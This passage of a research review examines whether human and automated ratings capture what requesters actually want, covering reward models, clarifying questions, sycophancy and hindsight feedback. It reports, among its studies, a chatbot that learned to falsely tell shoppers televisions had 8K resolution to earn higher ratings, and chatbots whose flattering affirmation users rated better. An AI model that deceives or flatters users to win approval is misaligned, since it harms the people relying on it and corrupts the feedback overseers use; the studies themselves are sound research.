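Zhang and colleagues developed reward models that predict a range of scores, building on the distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Their main version predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response, then uses them to predict the share of raters who will give each verdict. A gap of less than half a point between two responses' scores counts as a tie, a gap of 0.5 to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and a larger gap as a strong one. Training adjusts the predictions to match the actual shares. The earlier method did not account for ties or the strength of preferences.

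Suppose two responses have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that about 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while about 23% will strongly prefer one response and about 23% the other. The model can therefore represent a tie and a dispute differently even though the means are equal.

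The researchers measured how well each model distinguished pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, using the AUC described earlier, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | AUC, MultiPref | AUC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mean and deviation, earlier method | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
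| Mean and deviation, new method | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Probabilities for five scores | not tested | 0.648 | not tested | 65.9% |

The five-score version needs a separate score for each response, which only HelpSteer2 has. The best new model for each dataset improved the AUC by about 0.16 over an ordinary one, with little or no loss of accuracy. Even an AUC of 0.65 is modest, so the model could help developers choose which requests to examine but is too unreliable to settle individual cases. A wide range also doesn't show whether raters lacked a fact about the requester or had different tastes.

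The predicted ranges are hard to interpret for another reason. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the size of the ranges. To solve this, they add two labels for each response, one recording whether it clears a low bar for quality and the other whether it clears a high one.

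Suppose the low bar is at 0 and the high bar is at 1. If a response has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high one, its mean and standard deviation must both be about 1. If the chances are 60% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4.

With MultiPref as training data and labels from a DeepSeek model, this method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, from 71.7% to 80.4%, but lowered it on a second test, PPE-P, from 59.3% to 58.2%. Fang and colleagues derived the extra labels from automated scores, so they contain no new information about why people disagreed. Some of the improvement may come from the DeepSeek model's judgement.

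### Do automated judges penalise clarifying questions?

Automated judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge using Chatbot Arena's evaluation prompt named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed, compared with 73.1% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

Developers can instead train a judge to predict how raters will split. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scored a judge against one vote at a time with the reward 1 − (p − y)², where p is the judge's stated probability that response B is better, and y is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of voters prefer B, a judge that answers 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while one that answers 1 earns only 0.70. For one model, the average squared error was 0.076 after this training, compared with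 0.107 using the best prompt. However, the votes came from a language model playing different personas, so the study doesn't show how well the judge would predict disagreement between people.

A judge that always picks a winner can disadvantage models that ask what the requester meant. Zhang and colleagues had a judge give responses to underspecified requests a score out of 10. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. The researchers didn't match the responses in other ways, so some of the gap may reflect differences in quality.

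They found the same tendency in WildBench, a test built from real users' requests. They used their reward model to find the 50 requests most likely to divide raters, and judged eight of these to be underspecified. In six of the eight, one of the models asked for clarification, and that model lost in five. One user wanted natural Spanish translations of an ambiguous slang phrase. A response that guessed the meaning scored 8. Another that asked what the phrase meant scored 2, though that response also warned that the phrase was suggestive. Six cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

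A low score for a clarifying question is sometimes right. Some requesters would rather have an imperfect answer than another question, and a response that covers several readings gives most of them something useful. But the value of a question depends on the answer that follows, which the judge doesn't see. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) addresses this by having raters score a question by the final answer it leads to.

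Low scores for clarifying questions could teach models not to ask them. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When they just had to respond, the models usually answered directly, and even those most likely to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

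Su and Cardie suggest that models behave this way because raters reward direct answers, but they didn't vary the rewards to test this. The figures may overstate how well the models recognised ambiguity, since many models also called clear questions ambiguous. The ten models include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but none of the leading models of 2026, which may ask for clarification more often.

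## Is the requester's own rating the right standard?

Studies that compare requesters with outside raters usually treat the requester's rating as the truth. This makes sense for judging what the requester meant, but less sense for judging whether the answer was correct or helped the requester. Requesters also sometimes give a different rating when they judge the same answer again.

Suppose a friend has pulled out of a shared holiday, and the requester asks a chatbot to write a blunt message telling the friend off. The response could succeed by at least four standards:

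- **What the requester asked for:** a blunt message.
- **What the requester wanted:** perhaps an apology, which the message was supposed to produce.
- **What the requester would approve later:** perhaps a calmer message, or advice to wait a day before sending anything.
- **What benefits the requester:** perhaps keeping the friendship, even if the requester never gives the chatbot any credit for it.

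Intent fulfilment is mostly about what the requester wanted. But someone who rates a response right after reading it reports how much they like it at that moment, which may not match any of the four.

### Can requesters tell whether a response is right for them?

A requester with high blood pressure may not realise that an answer about coffee has left out something important. People can also be satisfied with a service that has failed, as the human panel in the Amazon study was.

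In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their own lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version set up to affirm the user's actions, and the rest talked to a version set up not to. People who talked to the affirming version rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

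If these people valued the relationship, they gave higher ratings to the chatbot that served them worse. But nobody established who was at fault in each conflict, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation, not what later happened to the relationships.

People seem to show this preference even without a personal stake. In another experiment, 804 people each read about a hypothetical dispute and rated one response as if they were the person involved. Online readers had judged that person to be in the wrong, yet participants again rated the affirming response about 9% higher. Outside raters who imagine themselves as the requester may therefore adopt the requester's bias as well as the requester's point of view.

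In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same preference in three datasets used to train and rank models. They had a language model judge whether each claim in a user's message was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more with the user's claims, minus how often it agreed less. Community Alignment is a dataset of ratings from five countries, designed to study differences in values.

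| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6% | +10.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claim | +14.2% | +14.5% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral claim | +19.6% | +14.7% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral claim | +23.4% | +3.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement was harmless, because people were choosing responses that agreed with valid claims. Agreement with invalid moral claims is the worrying kind. For these claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, who vote on answers to their own requests, strongly favoured responses that took their side, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured responses that didn't.

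The datasets contain different requests and responses, so the contrast doesn't show that being the requester caused the preference. The measurements are also rough. When two other language models graded many of the same pairs, the three models' grades often differed on which response was more agreeable (kappa of 0.29 to 0.41). Calling a moral claim "invalid" is itself a moral judgement, which here came from a language model.

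Some requesters want to be told when they are wrong, and their votes can reflect that. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims but seemed open to correction, they slightly favoured the less agreeable response (a margin of −3.5%).

Agreement can also be hard to notice. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The friend and therapist versions both offered more comfort than the default. But the friend version more often endorsed the poster's interpretation of what happened or judgement of other people, while the therapist version more often suggested another way of seeing things.

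The researchers then showed a sample of 90 responses to 94 adults without clinical training. The majority of these raters noticed 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained experts had both identified. They rated the three versions almost equally helpful, at 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4.

Despite the study's title, these raters were judging responses to other people's posts. The posters might have noticed more, because they knew what had happened, or less, because they wanted support. The 60% figure comes from only 30 endorsements, so the true rate could be from about 42% to 75%. Endorsement isn't always harmful, since some posters really had been treated badly. The researchers also didn't measure how anyone felt or acted afterwards.

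### Do ratings depend on anything besides the response?

A requester's opinion of a model can depend on what they heard about it beforehand. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They assigned each of 162 participants to one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. Before using the model, each participant saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the assigned model for a third of participants, a stronger model from the same family for another third, and a weaker one for the rest.

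| Rating before use | Oversold | Described accurately | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and easy to use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligent (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

The gaps between the oversold and undersold groups were 0.43 and 0.66 standard deviations, which is unsurprising because participants had only the description to go on at this stage. Everyone then used their model to recreate an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, but the gap didn't fully close.

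The weakest model in each family can't be undersold and the strongest can't be oversold, so the oversold group used weaker models on average. If ratings had depended only on what the models could do, the oversold group should have been less impressed than the undersold group, which makes the remaining gap more striking.

The advertising had no clear effect on the quality of the finished work, while stronger models improved it. But the quality of a participant's work didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed. Their opinion improved when they felt the model had met their expectations and when they became more confident working with it.

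Part of this result may come from how the researchers measured quality. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. A measure this noisy would hide a modest link between quality and opinion. Feeling that a model met expectations is also an opinion about the model, so it should correlate with another opinion about the same model.

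Participants rated the model as a whole, not individual responses. Chatbot Arena keeps the models anonymous, so advertising should matter less there, unless voters recognise a model from its style. Advertising is more likely to influence ratings when a company asks customers to rate a product whose name and reputation they know.

People's beliefs about what an AI agent can do can also affect how they compare its behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that people's preferences between examples of an agent's behaviour changed when researchers changed those beliefs. This may be sensible, since a risky plan is a worse choice for an agent that can't carry it out. But it means two people who want the same result can judge the same behaviour differently.

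### Does the requester have a fixed intent to report?

Recovering a requester's intent assumes that the intent is settled. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their choice of response 68% of the time after three days. They seemed more consistent when their first preference was stronger. They repeated 34 of 46 choices (74%) when they had called one response "much better", but only 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance.

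The low consistency doesn't prove that these people had no settled intent. They were judging responses to requests from their past ChatGPT conversations, so the original need may have passed. Some changed verdicts may also have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes more extreme cases from PRISM, whose participants rated replies to their own messages. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers think this participant had no real preference about a routine greeting. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers think this participant constructed a preference on the spot, and saw the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other.

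When the same participant rated two identical or very similar exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of 683 pairs, so most were fairly consistent. But a participant who types a greeting for a paid study has no need that a reply could meet. Participants also often rated several replies to one message, so a score of 10 or 100 might partly reflect how that reply compared with the others.

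Sometimes people learn what they want by looking at responses. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners build automated checks for a language model that picked out names from tweets. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. The researchers call this criteria drift.

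Two participants had a rule that everything the model picked out must be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke the rule, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant began to wonder whether "Nike" was an acceptable output when the tweet said "#Nike".

The hashtag case looks like discovery, because the participant had never considered the question. The relaxed rule may be discovery too, if the participants realised that a few stray words did no harm, or they may have lowered their standards to fit what the model could do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people revised their criteria after seeing outputs, and raises the same doubt about whether they were refining them or just reacting to those particular outputs.

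Requesters' later ratings are better evidence of intent than their earlier ones if they are discovering what they want, but worse if they are adapting to what they are shown. Consistent ratings don't show which is happening, since one of the nine practitioners twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades. The practitioners were also working on a task the researchers had supplied, so they may have been less sure what they wanted than someone with a need of their own.

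Requesters can also make mistakes. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023), seven researchers judged over 10,000 web pages for search topics they had written. Two outside assessors also judged each page. The researchers then rechecked 218 pages that they had rejected but both outside assessors had accepted, with at least one assessor rating the page highly relevant. They reversed their verdict on 102 (47%). In their notes on the pages they now considered highly relevant, they often wrote that they didn't know how they had missed them.

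The rate varied from 13% for one researcher to 100% for another, who had only four pages to review. It isn't an error rate for requesters in general, because these were the pages where an error was most likely. The researchers also knew that the outside assessors had disagreed with them, which may have swayed them. And they had about nine pages per topic to check, compared with about 207 in the first round, so they could read more carefully. Even so, anyone who treated the researchers' first verdicts as correct would have wrongly counted nearly half of these disagreements as the outside assessors' errors.

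### Can unstable ratings still average to something real?

The usual reply to these objections is that noisy measurements can still give a good result if there are enough of them. Suppose a requester picks the response they really prefer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If asked three times, they would pick it at least twice in about 90% of cases. If asked nine times, they would pick it at least five times in about 98% of cases. Developers rarely ask the same person nine times, but averaging over many requests makes rankings more stable in a similar way, as it did for the search systems in TREC.

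In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 scientists to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of a single rating was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their score exactly. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's score had to change by more than 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. Yet the weight the scientists gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed much the same.

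A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a reliability of 0.59 for a single rating, the average of four ratings made on separate occasions would have a reliability of 0.85, assuming the errors on each occasion are independent.

Averages over many people can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of where to place advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human ratings into random halves and found a reliability of about 0.97 between the preferences estimated from each. But this shows only that another sample of similar ratings would give the same result. If everyone who rates a response likes flattery, flattery will score well in both halves.

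*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* accepts the averaging argument for weak preferences. Someone who chooses A in three situations out of four has a real leaning towards A, and a model can reasonably learn it. But the paper argues that averaging fails when people have no preference at all, or when their answers depend on something irrelevant, such as wording or the order of the options.

People who have no preference seem to be a less serious problem for rankings. If they choose at random, they shrink the gap between two models but don't reverse it. They do harm if they choose by whatever is easiest to see, because their combined votes then favor surface polish, a preference none of them would defend.

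The researchers cite a separate dataset, in which people rated how harmful various requests were, as evidence that inconsistency isn't random. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The gap in ratings may partly be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. These people were also judging harm, not whether a response met their own needs.

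A shift in ratings that everyone shares doesn't average out either. Zhang, Wang and Chen used scientists' first ratings to tune an AI system that selected research ideas, and the scientists seemed to prefer its new selection. But they also rated the idea repeated from the first round 0.44 points higher on average, an increase that could be chance. Once the researchers adjusted for that increase, the system's improvement disappeared.

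Averaging people's ratings of how much they like a response doesn't show whether the response helped them. Cheng and colleagues had hundreds of participants in each experiment, and on average the participants clearly favoured the chatbot that affirmed people's actions.

### Which standard could an outside rater judge better?

The answer differs for each of the four standards. The table is a judgement based on the evidence so far, because no study has measured all four for the same responses.

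| Standard | Who is probably best placed to judge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What the requester asked for | A careful outside rater | The wording may leave the answer open |
| What the requester wanted | The requester | Mood, expectations and forgetting affect the rating |
| What the requester would approve later | The requester, at a later date | Hindsight may change what they think they wanted |
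| What benefits the requester | An expert who knows the requester's circumstances | Someone has to decide what counts as a benefit |

An outside rater can check a response against the words of the request as well as the requester can, and perhaps more patiently, as with the pages that Sakai and colleagues had overlooked. Motivation seems to matter. On 25 of the topics, one group of outside assessors ranked the search systems much as the topic writers did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.74 on a common measure of search quality. Another group, given the same instructions, reached only 0.49.

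Outside raters are weakest at judging what the requester wanted, even with background information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an automated judge that saw stored facts about each user predicted only 59.6% of their clear preferences. The users' own inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. People repeated 74% of their strong choices, so a judge that knew each user's settled preference should have reached about 85%.

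It is harder to say who can best predict what a requester would approve later. A stranger might predict that someone who wants to send a friend an angry message will regret it, even if the sender doesn't expect to. But the stranger doesn't know whether the friend has let the sender down ten times before. Asking the requester again once the outcome is known would test both predictions.

Experts can judge benefit better than a requester who lacks the relevant knowledge. A doctor who knew about the requester's condition could see that the coffee answer should have mentioned blood pressure. Automated judges may also help. Chi and colleagues gave two of them detailed definitions of endorsement, and the judges' scores agreed with the experts' average better (kappa of 0.63 and 0.65) than the untrained raters' average did (0.41). However, the two experts agreed only moderately with each other (0.40),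 and a judge can spot an endorsement without knowing whether it did harm.

Letting outsiders decide what benefits a requester also has a drawback. An expert might prefer a response that would save a friendship the requester has good reasons to end. Requesters have a strong claim to decide what their own lives should be like, even if they are poor judges of which response will help them achieve that.

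A developer can defer to someone's values without deferring to their rating. Cheng and colleagues' participants said that the response was good, but they never said that they would rather feel vindicated than repair the relationship. To respect their values, a developer would need to ask what they hope will happen, then have someone with the relevant knowledge judge which response makes that outcome more likely.

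## How can the requester's intent be recovered?

Developers who want ratings to reflect how well a response fulfils the requester's intent need a way to find out that intent. They can ask the requester, have a judge assume an intent and rate accordingly, wait to see how the response turned out, or infer the intent from what the requester does next. All of these methods have improved results in tests, but most of the tests used simulated requesters, and each method can get the intent wrong for different reasons.

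### When is a clarifying question worth asking?

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about what they wanted, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). The interviews lasted five minutes, and GPT-4 chose each question based on the earlier answers. Some participants got open-ended questions, some got yes-or-no questions, and others judged example cases that GPT-4 made up. GPT-4 then read the transcript and predicted how the person would judge new cases. The topics were which articles the person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

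The study had 388 participants, some of whom wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed. Interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Many of these differences were not statistically significant. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

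However, people can misdescribe what they want. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. In the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. Asking people to judge example cases was the only interview method that clearly helped in that task, perhaps because people looking at a concrete case notice a consequence of their rule that they hadn't considered.

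A five-minute interview might be worthwhile for a tool that someone will use every day, but not for a single question about coffee. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, developed a system called REVOIR that decides whether a question is worth the requester's time. In its simplest form, the rule is to ask if:

expected value of the best response after hearing the answer − cost of the question > expected value of the best response now

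In the antibiotics example, the simple response is worth 1 to a schoolchild and nothing to a pharmacist, who would get 1.2 from the technical one. If there is a 55% chance that the requester is a schoolchild, the best response without asking has an expected value of 0.65. Knowing who the requester is raises this by 0.44 to 1.09, so it is worth asking if the question takes time and effort that the requester values at 0.1.

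If the chance that the requester was a schoolchild were 95%, the simple response would already be worth 0.95, and asking would raise this only to 1.01. That gain of 0.06 is smaller than the 0.1 penalty for asking. Some questions have no value even when the assistant is very unsure of the answer. Asking whether the child lives in France or Belgium would reduce uncertainty about the requester, but it wouldn't change the best response.

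The calculation changes if the requester can correct a bad response. Suppose the assistant sends the simple response without asking, and a pharmacist who receives it has to request a technical one, which lowers the value to the pharmacist by 0.1. The expected value is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 1.1 = 1.045, which is higher than the 0.99 from asking first because the reduction applies only to pharmacists. But if reading the wrong response lowers the value to a pharmacist by another 0.2, the expected value falls to 0.955 and asking first is better.

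REVOIR estimates these values with a language model. The model lists several possible intents, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and drafts candidate questions and responses. It then simulates how a person with each intent would answer each question and scores the response that would follow.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions and on household tasks such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences. On the factual questions, methods that asked whatever would most reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4 mini they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Having GPT-5.4 mini reason for longer didn't help it recognise when to ask. Above the "low" reasoning setting, it asked very few questions.

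In the household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the hidden preferences when it had examples of other people's preferences, and about 50% when it didn't. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than a system that always asked, so some of its advantage must come from making better use of the answers.

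In both tests, language models played the requesters and answered the questions put to them. Real people may ignore a question or answer a different one. The method also depends on the list of possible intents. If the list omits the possibility that someone asking about coffee has high blood pressure, the model will assign no value to asking about health. Because the method looks only one question ahead, it can also miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

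### Can a judge use an intent once it has one?

An answer to a clarifying question helps a rating only if the judge takes it into account. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split rating into two steps. The first is to choose a context, such as "explain it to a five-year-old", and the second is to judge the responses under that context. They show that the total error can't exceed the sum of the errors from the two steps:

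|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

Δ is the true difference in value between two responses, and Δ̂ is the judge's estimate of it. The true context is c, and ĉ is the context the judge assumes. The first term on the right-hand side measures the judge's error when it has the true context. The second measures how much its estimate changes when it assumes the wrong context.

Suppose a pharmacist asked about antibiotics, so the simple response is worth 1.2 less than the technical one. A judge that knew a pharmacist had asked might put the difference at −1.0, an error of 0.2. If the judge assumes a schoolchild asked, it puts the difference at +0.8, an error of 2.0. The wrong assumption accounts for 1.8 of that error, the gap between the judge's two estimates. For a question about the capital of France, a wrong assumption would add almost no error, because the judge would give the same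 verdict whoever asked.

A more specific context makes judging easier but is harder to guess. At one extreme, the context could name the better response. The judge would then make no mistakes, but guessing the context would be as hard as judging the responses without it.

To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write requests, each with two contexts and two responses, so that each context made a different response better. In one example, someone asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class needs the essay with nutritional facts and history, while a student in a business competition needs the one about the food industry. A judge that ignores the context is right half the time. Each context was either a short criterion for the response or a description of the requester's situation. When people checked 100 samples of each kind, they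 agreed with the intended answer on 97% of the criteria and 95% of the situations.

The researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 of these pairs, along with other data. They tested it on 1,000 new pairs and on Multifaceted Bench, another team's set of requests with varied instructions.

| Judge | No context | Criterion | Situation | Multifaceted Bench, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
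| Mistral 7B reward model, before the extra training | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same model, after the extra training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The trained model scored almost perfectly on data from the same source as its training examples. Its score of 78.7% on the other team's data is a better guide to how well the skill transfers.

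Judges sometimes ignored the context. The researchers added an instruction to Chatbot Arena comparisons saying that the goal was to collect bad examples, so worse responses should score higher. The original Mistral reward model still preferred the response the voter had liked in 64.8% of cases, down from 77.6% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's rate fell from 72.0% to 39.3%, so it mostly followed the instruction. Even the specially trained model's rate fell only to 51.8%.

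Guessing the context seems to be the harder step for real requests. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the request and the two responses, the trained model's agreement with Chatbot Arena voters rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4's input also included the voter's choice, agreement reached 90.9%. That figure is partly circular, because a context written with knowledge of the vote can reveal it. But the small gain without the vote suggests that a plausible guess adds little to the assumptions already built into a reward model.

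A judge can also react strongly to a description of the requester. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, automated judges compared responses to the same coding requests for different kinds of users. They preferred GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons when judging for a beginner and in 91% when judging for an advanced user. When a model rewrote the requests as a beginner might phrase them, GPT-5.1's share rose from 3% to 77%. Neutral rewording raised it only to 6%. Swings this large could reverse a ranking, so the judge needs an accurate idea of what beginners want.

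### What do raters learn by waiting?

Raters can wait to see more of the conversation before judging a response, instead of guessing how well it will serve the requester. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) use this idea in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They took factual questions for which different people had given different correct answers, and treated each answer as what one requester wanted. A model either answered directly or asked a clarifying question. If it asked, a simulated requester replied and the model then gave a final answer. The score was the share of requesters who got the answer they wanted, with ties going to the direct response.

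Suppose four people ask who won the football final, and two of them mean American football. A direct answer about one sport satisfies two of the four and scores 0.5. Asking "Which kind of football?" scores 1 if the model then answers everyone correctly. A rater who sees only the first reply has no reason to prefer the question if the direct answer covers the sport they meant.

The researchers trained three small models to ask clarifying questions, then improved the questions using labels that came either from an ordinary reward model that saw only the question or from the final answers. The table gives F1 scores, which here combine the share of expected answers a system found with the share of its answers that were right.

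| Base model | Answers directly | Asks, with ordinary labels | Asks, with final-answer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Judging clarifying questions by their results therefore added 4 to 6 points over ordinary labels. But some of the gain from asking them is probably unrelated to intent. Asking raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9 on requests with only one right answer, almost as much as on ambiguous ones (19.2 to 31.7). The simulated requesters knew the answer they wanted, and although the researchers removed replies that contained it, the remaining replies may have hinted at it.

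The systems in the table always asked a clarifying question. When a version of Llama 2 could choose whether to ask, its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The scoring also gives every interpretation the same weight, so a system trained this way may ask too often when, for example, 95% of the people who type a question mean the same thing.

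Delaying the rating until the requester has seen the outcome can show whether the response helped. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers, who each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper couldn't. In ordinary training, the shopper rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. In hindsight training, the shopper learned whether the product met the requirement before rating the chatbot.

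With immediate ratings, the shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. Rating in hindsight removes the reward for such claims, because the simulated outcome depends on the product, not on what the chatbot said about it.

The researchers then tested the two kinds of chatbot with 200 people. True utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

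| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people rated the chatbots almost equally, although one served them far worse. An outside rater reading the same conversations would probably have missed the difference too, unless the rater could check the products.

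Hindsight was unusually easy in the study because every participant had one requirement that a product either met or didn't. The researchers also supplied that requirement, so nobody had to find out what the participants wanted. Outside the study, many outcomes are slow to appear or hard to trace. Someone with high blood pressure who follows bad advice about coffee may never connect the advice with how they feel a month later.

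### Do follow-up messages and edits reveal the intent?

Requesters often reveal what they wanted by complaining, rephrasing or asking for changes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) turns these messages into training data without a separate rater. The method compares how likely the model was to write each word of its response with how likely it would have been if it had already seen the follow-up:

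signal = log P(word, given the request and the follow-up) − log P(word, given the request only)

In one example, someone asks a model for a YES or NO on whether water is wet. The model answers YES and adds a full sentence, and the requester repeats that they wanted only YES or NO. If the complaint lowers the probability of the word after YES from 60% to 5%, the signal for that word is about −2.5, and training makes the word less likely. The signal for YES need not fall, so the model can learn which part of the response was wrong.

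However, follow-ups don't always help as training data. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether it helps to use the content of a follow-up in addition to its positive or negative tone. Using the content improved results on the short questions of MT Bench but not on the longer, more complex requests of WildBench.

A requester's feedback can also be mistaken or merely polite. Someone who says "thanks, that's fine" may have given up. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a verdict only when the requester can check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions instead of guessing what they mean. It also suggests learning from actions, since a shopper who politely gives up still buys nothing, and a returned item can reveal a problem that the shopper couldn't see at first. But actions can have unrelated causes, such as when someone returns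 a television because they lost their job.

Edits are more specific than complaints because they show what the requester would have preferred. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes an earlier system, PRELUDE, in which a language model uses a person's revisions of its drafts to try to reduce the editing they need to do. The approach that reduced editing the most looked up the person's revisions from similar tasks and wrote down the preferences they implied before producing a new draft.

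A passage the requester leaves alone is harder to interpret. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) simulates "weak" users, who act on only some of their preferences each time. Such a user might shorten an email but leave a tone they dislike. A system that treated unedited text as approved would wrongly learn that the user likes that tone.

If models could predict what people will ask to change, raters might not need to hear from the requester. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested this on real ChatGPT conversations in which someone asked for changes to code, a document or other work. Models read the conversation up to that request and made five guesses at what it would be. A guess counted only if it covered every change the person asked for. Kikuta divided the 1,136 test requests by whether they contained information that nobody could have inferred from the conversation.

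| Source of the five guesses | All requests | No new information | New information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47% | 57% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 26% | 33% | 8% |
| The same five popular requests every time | 17% | 20% | 9% |

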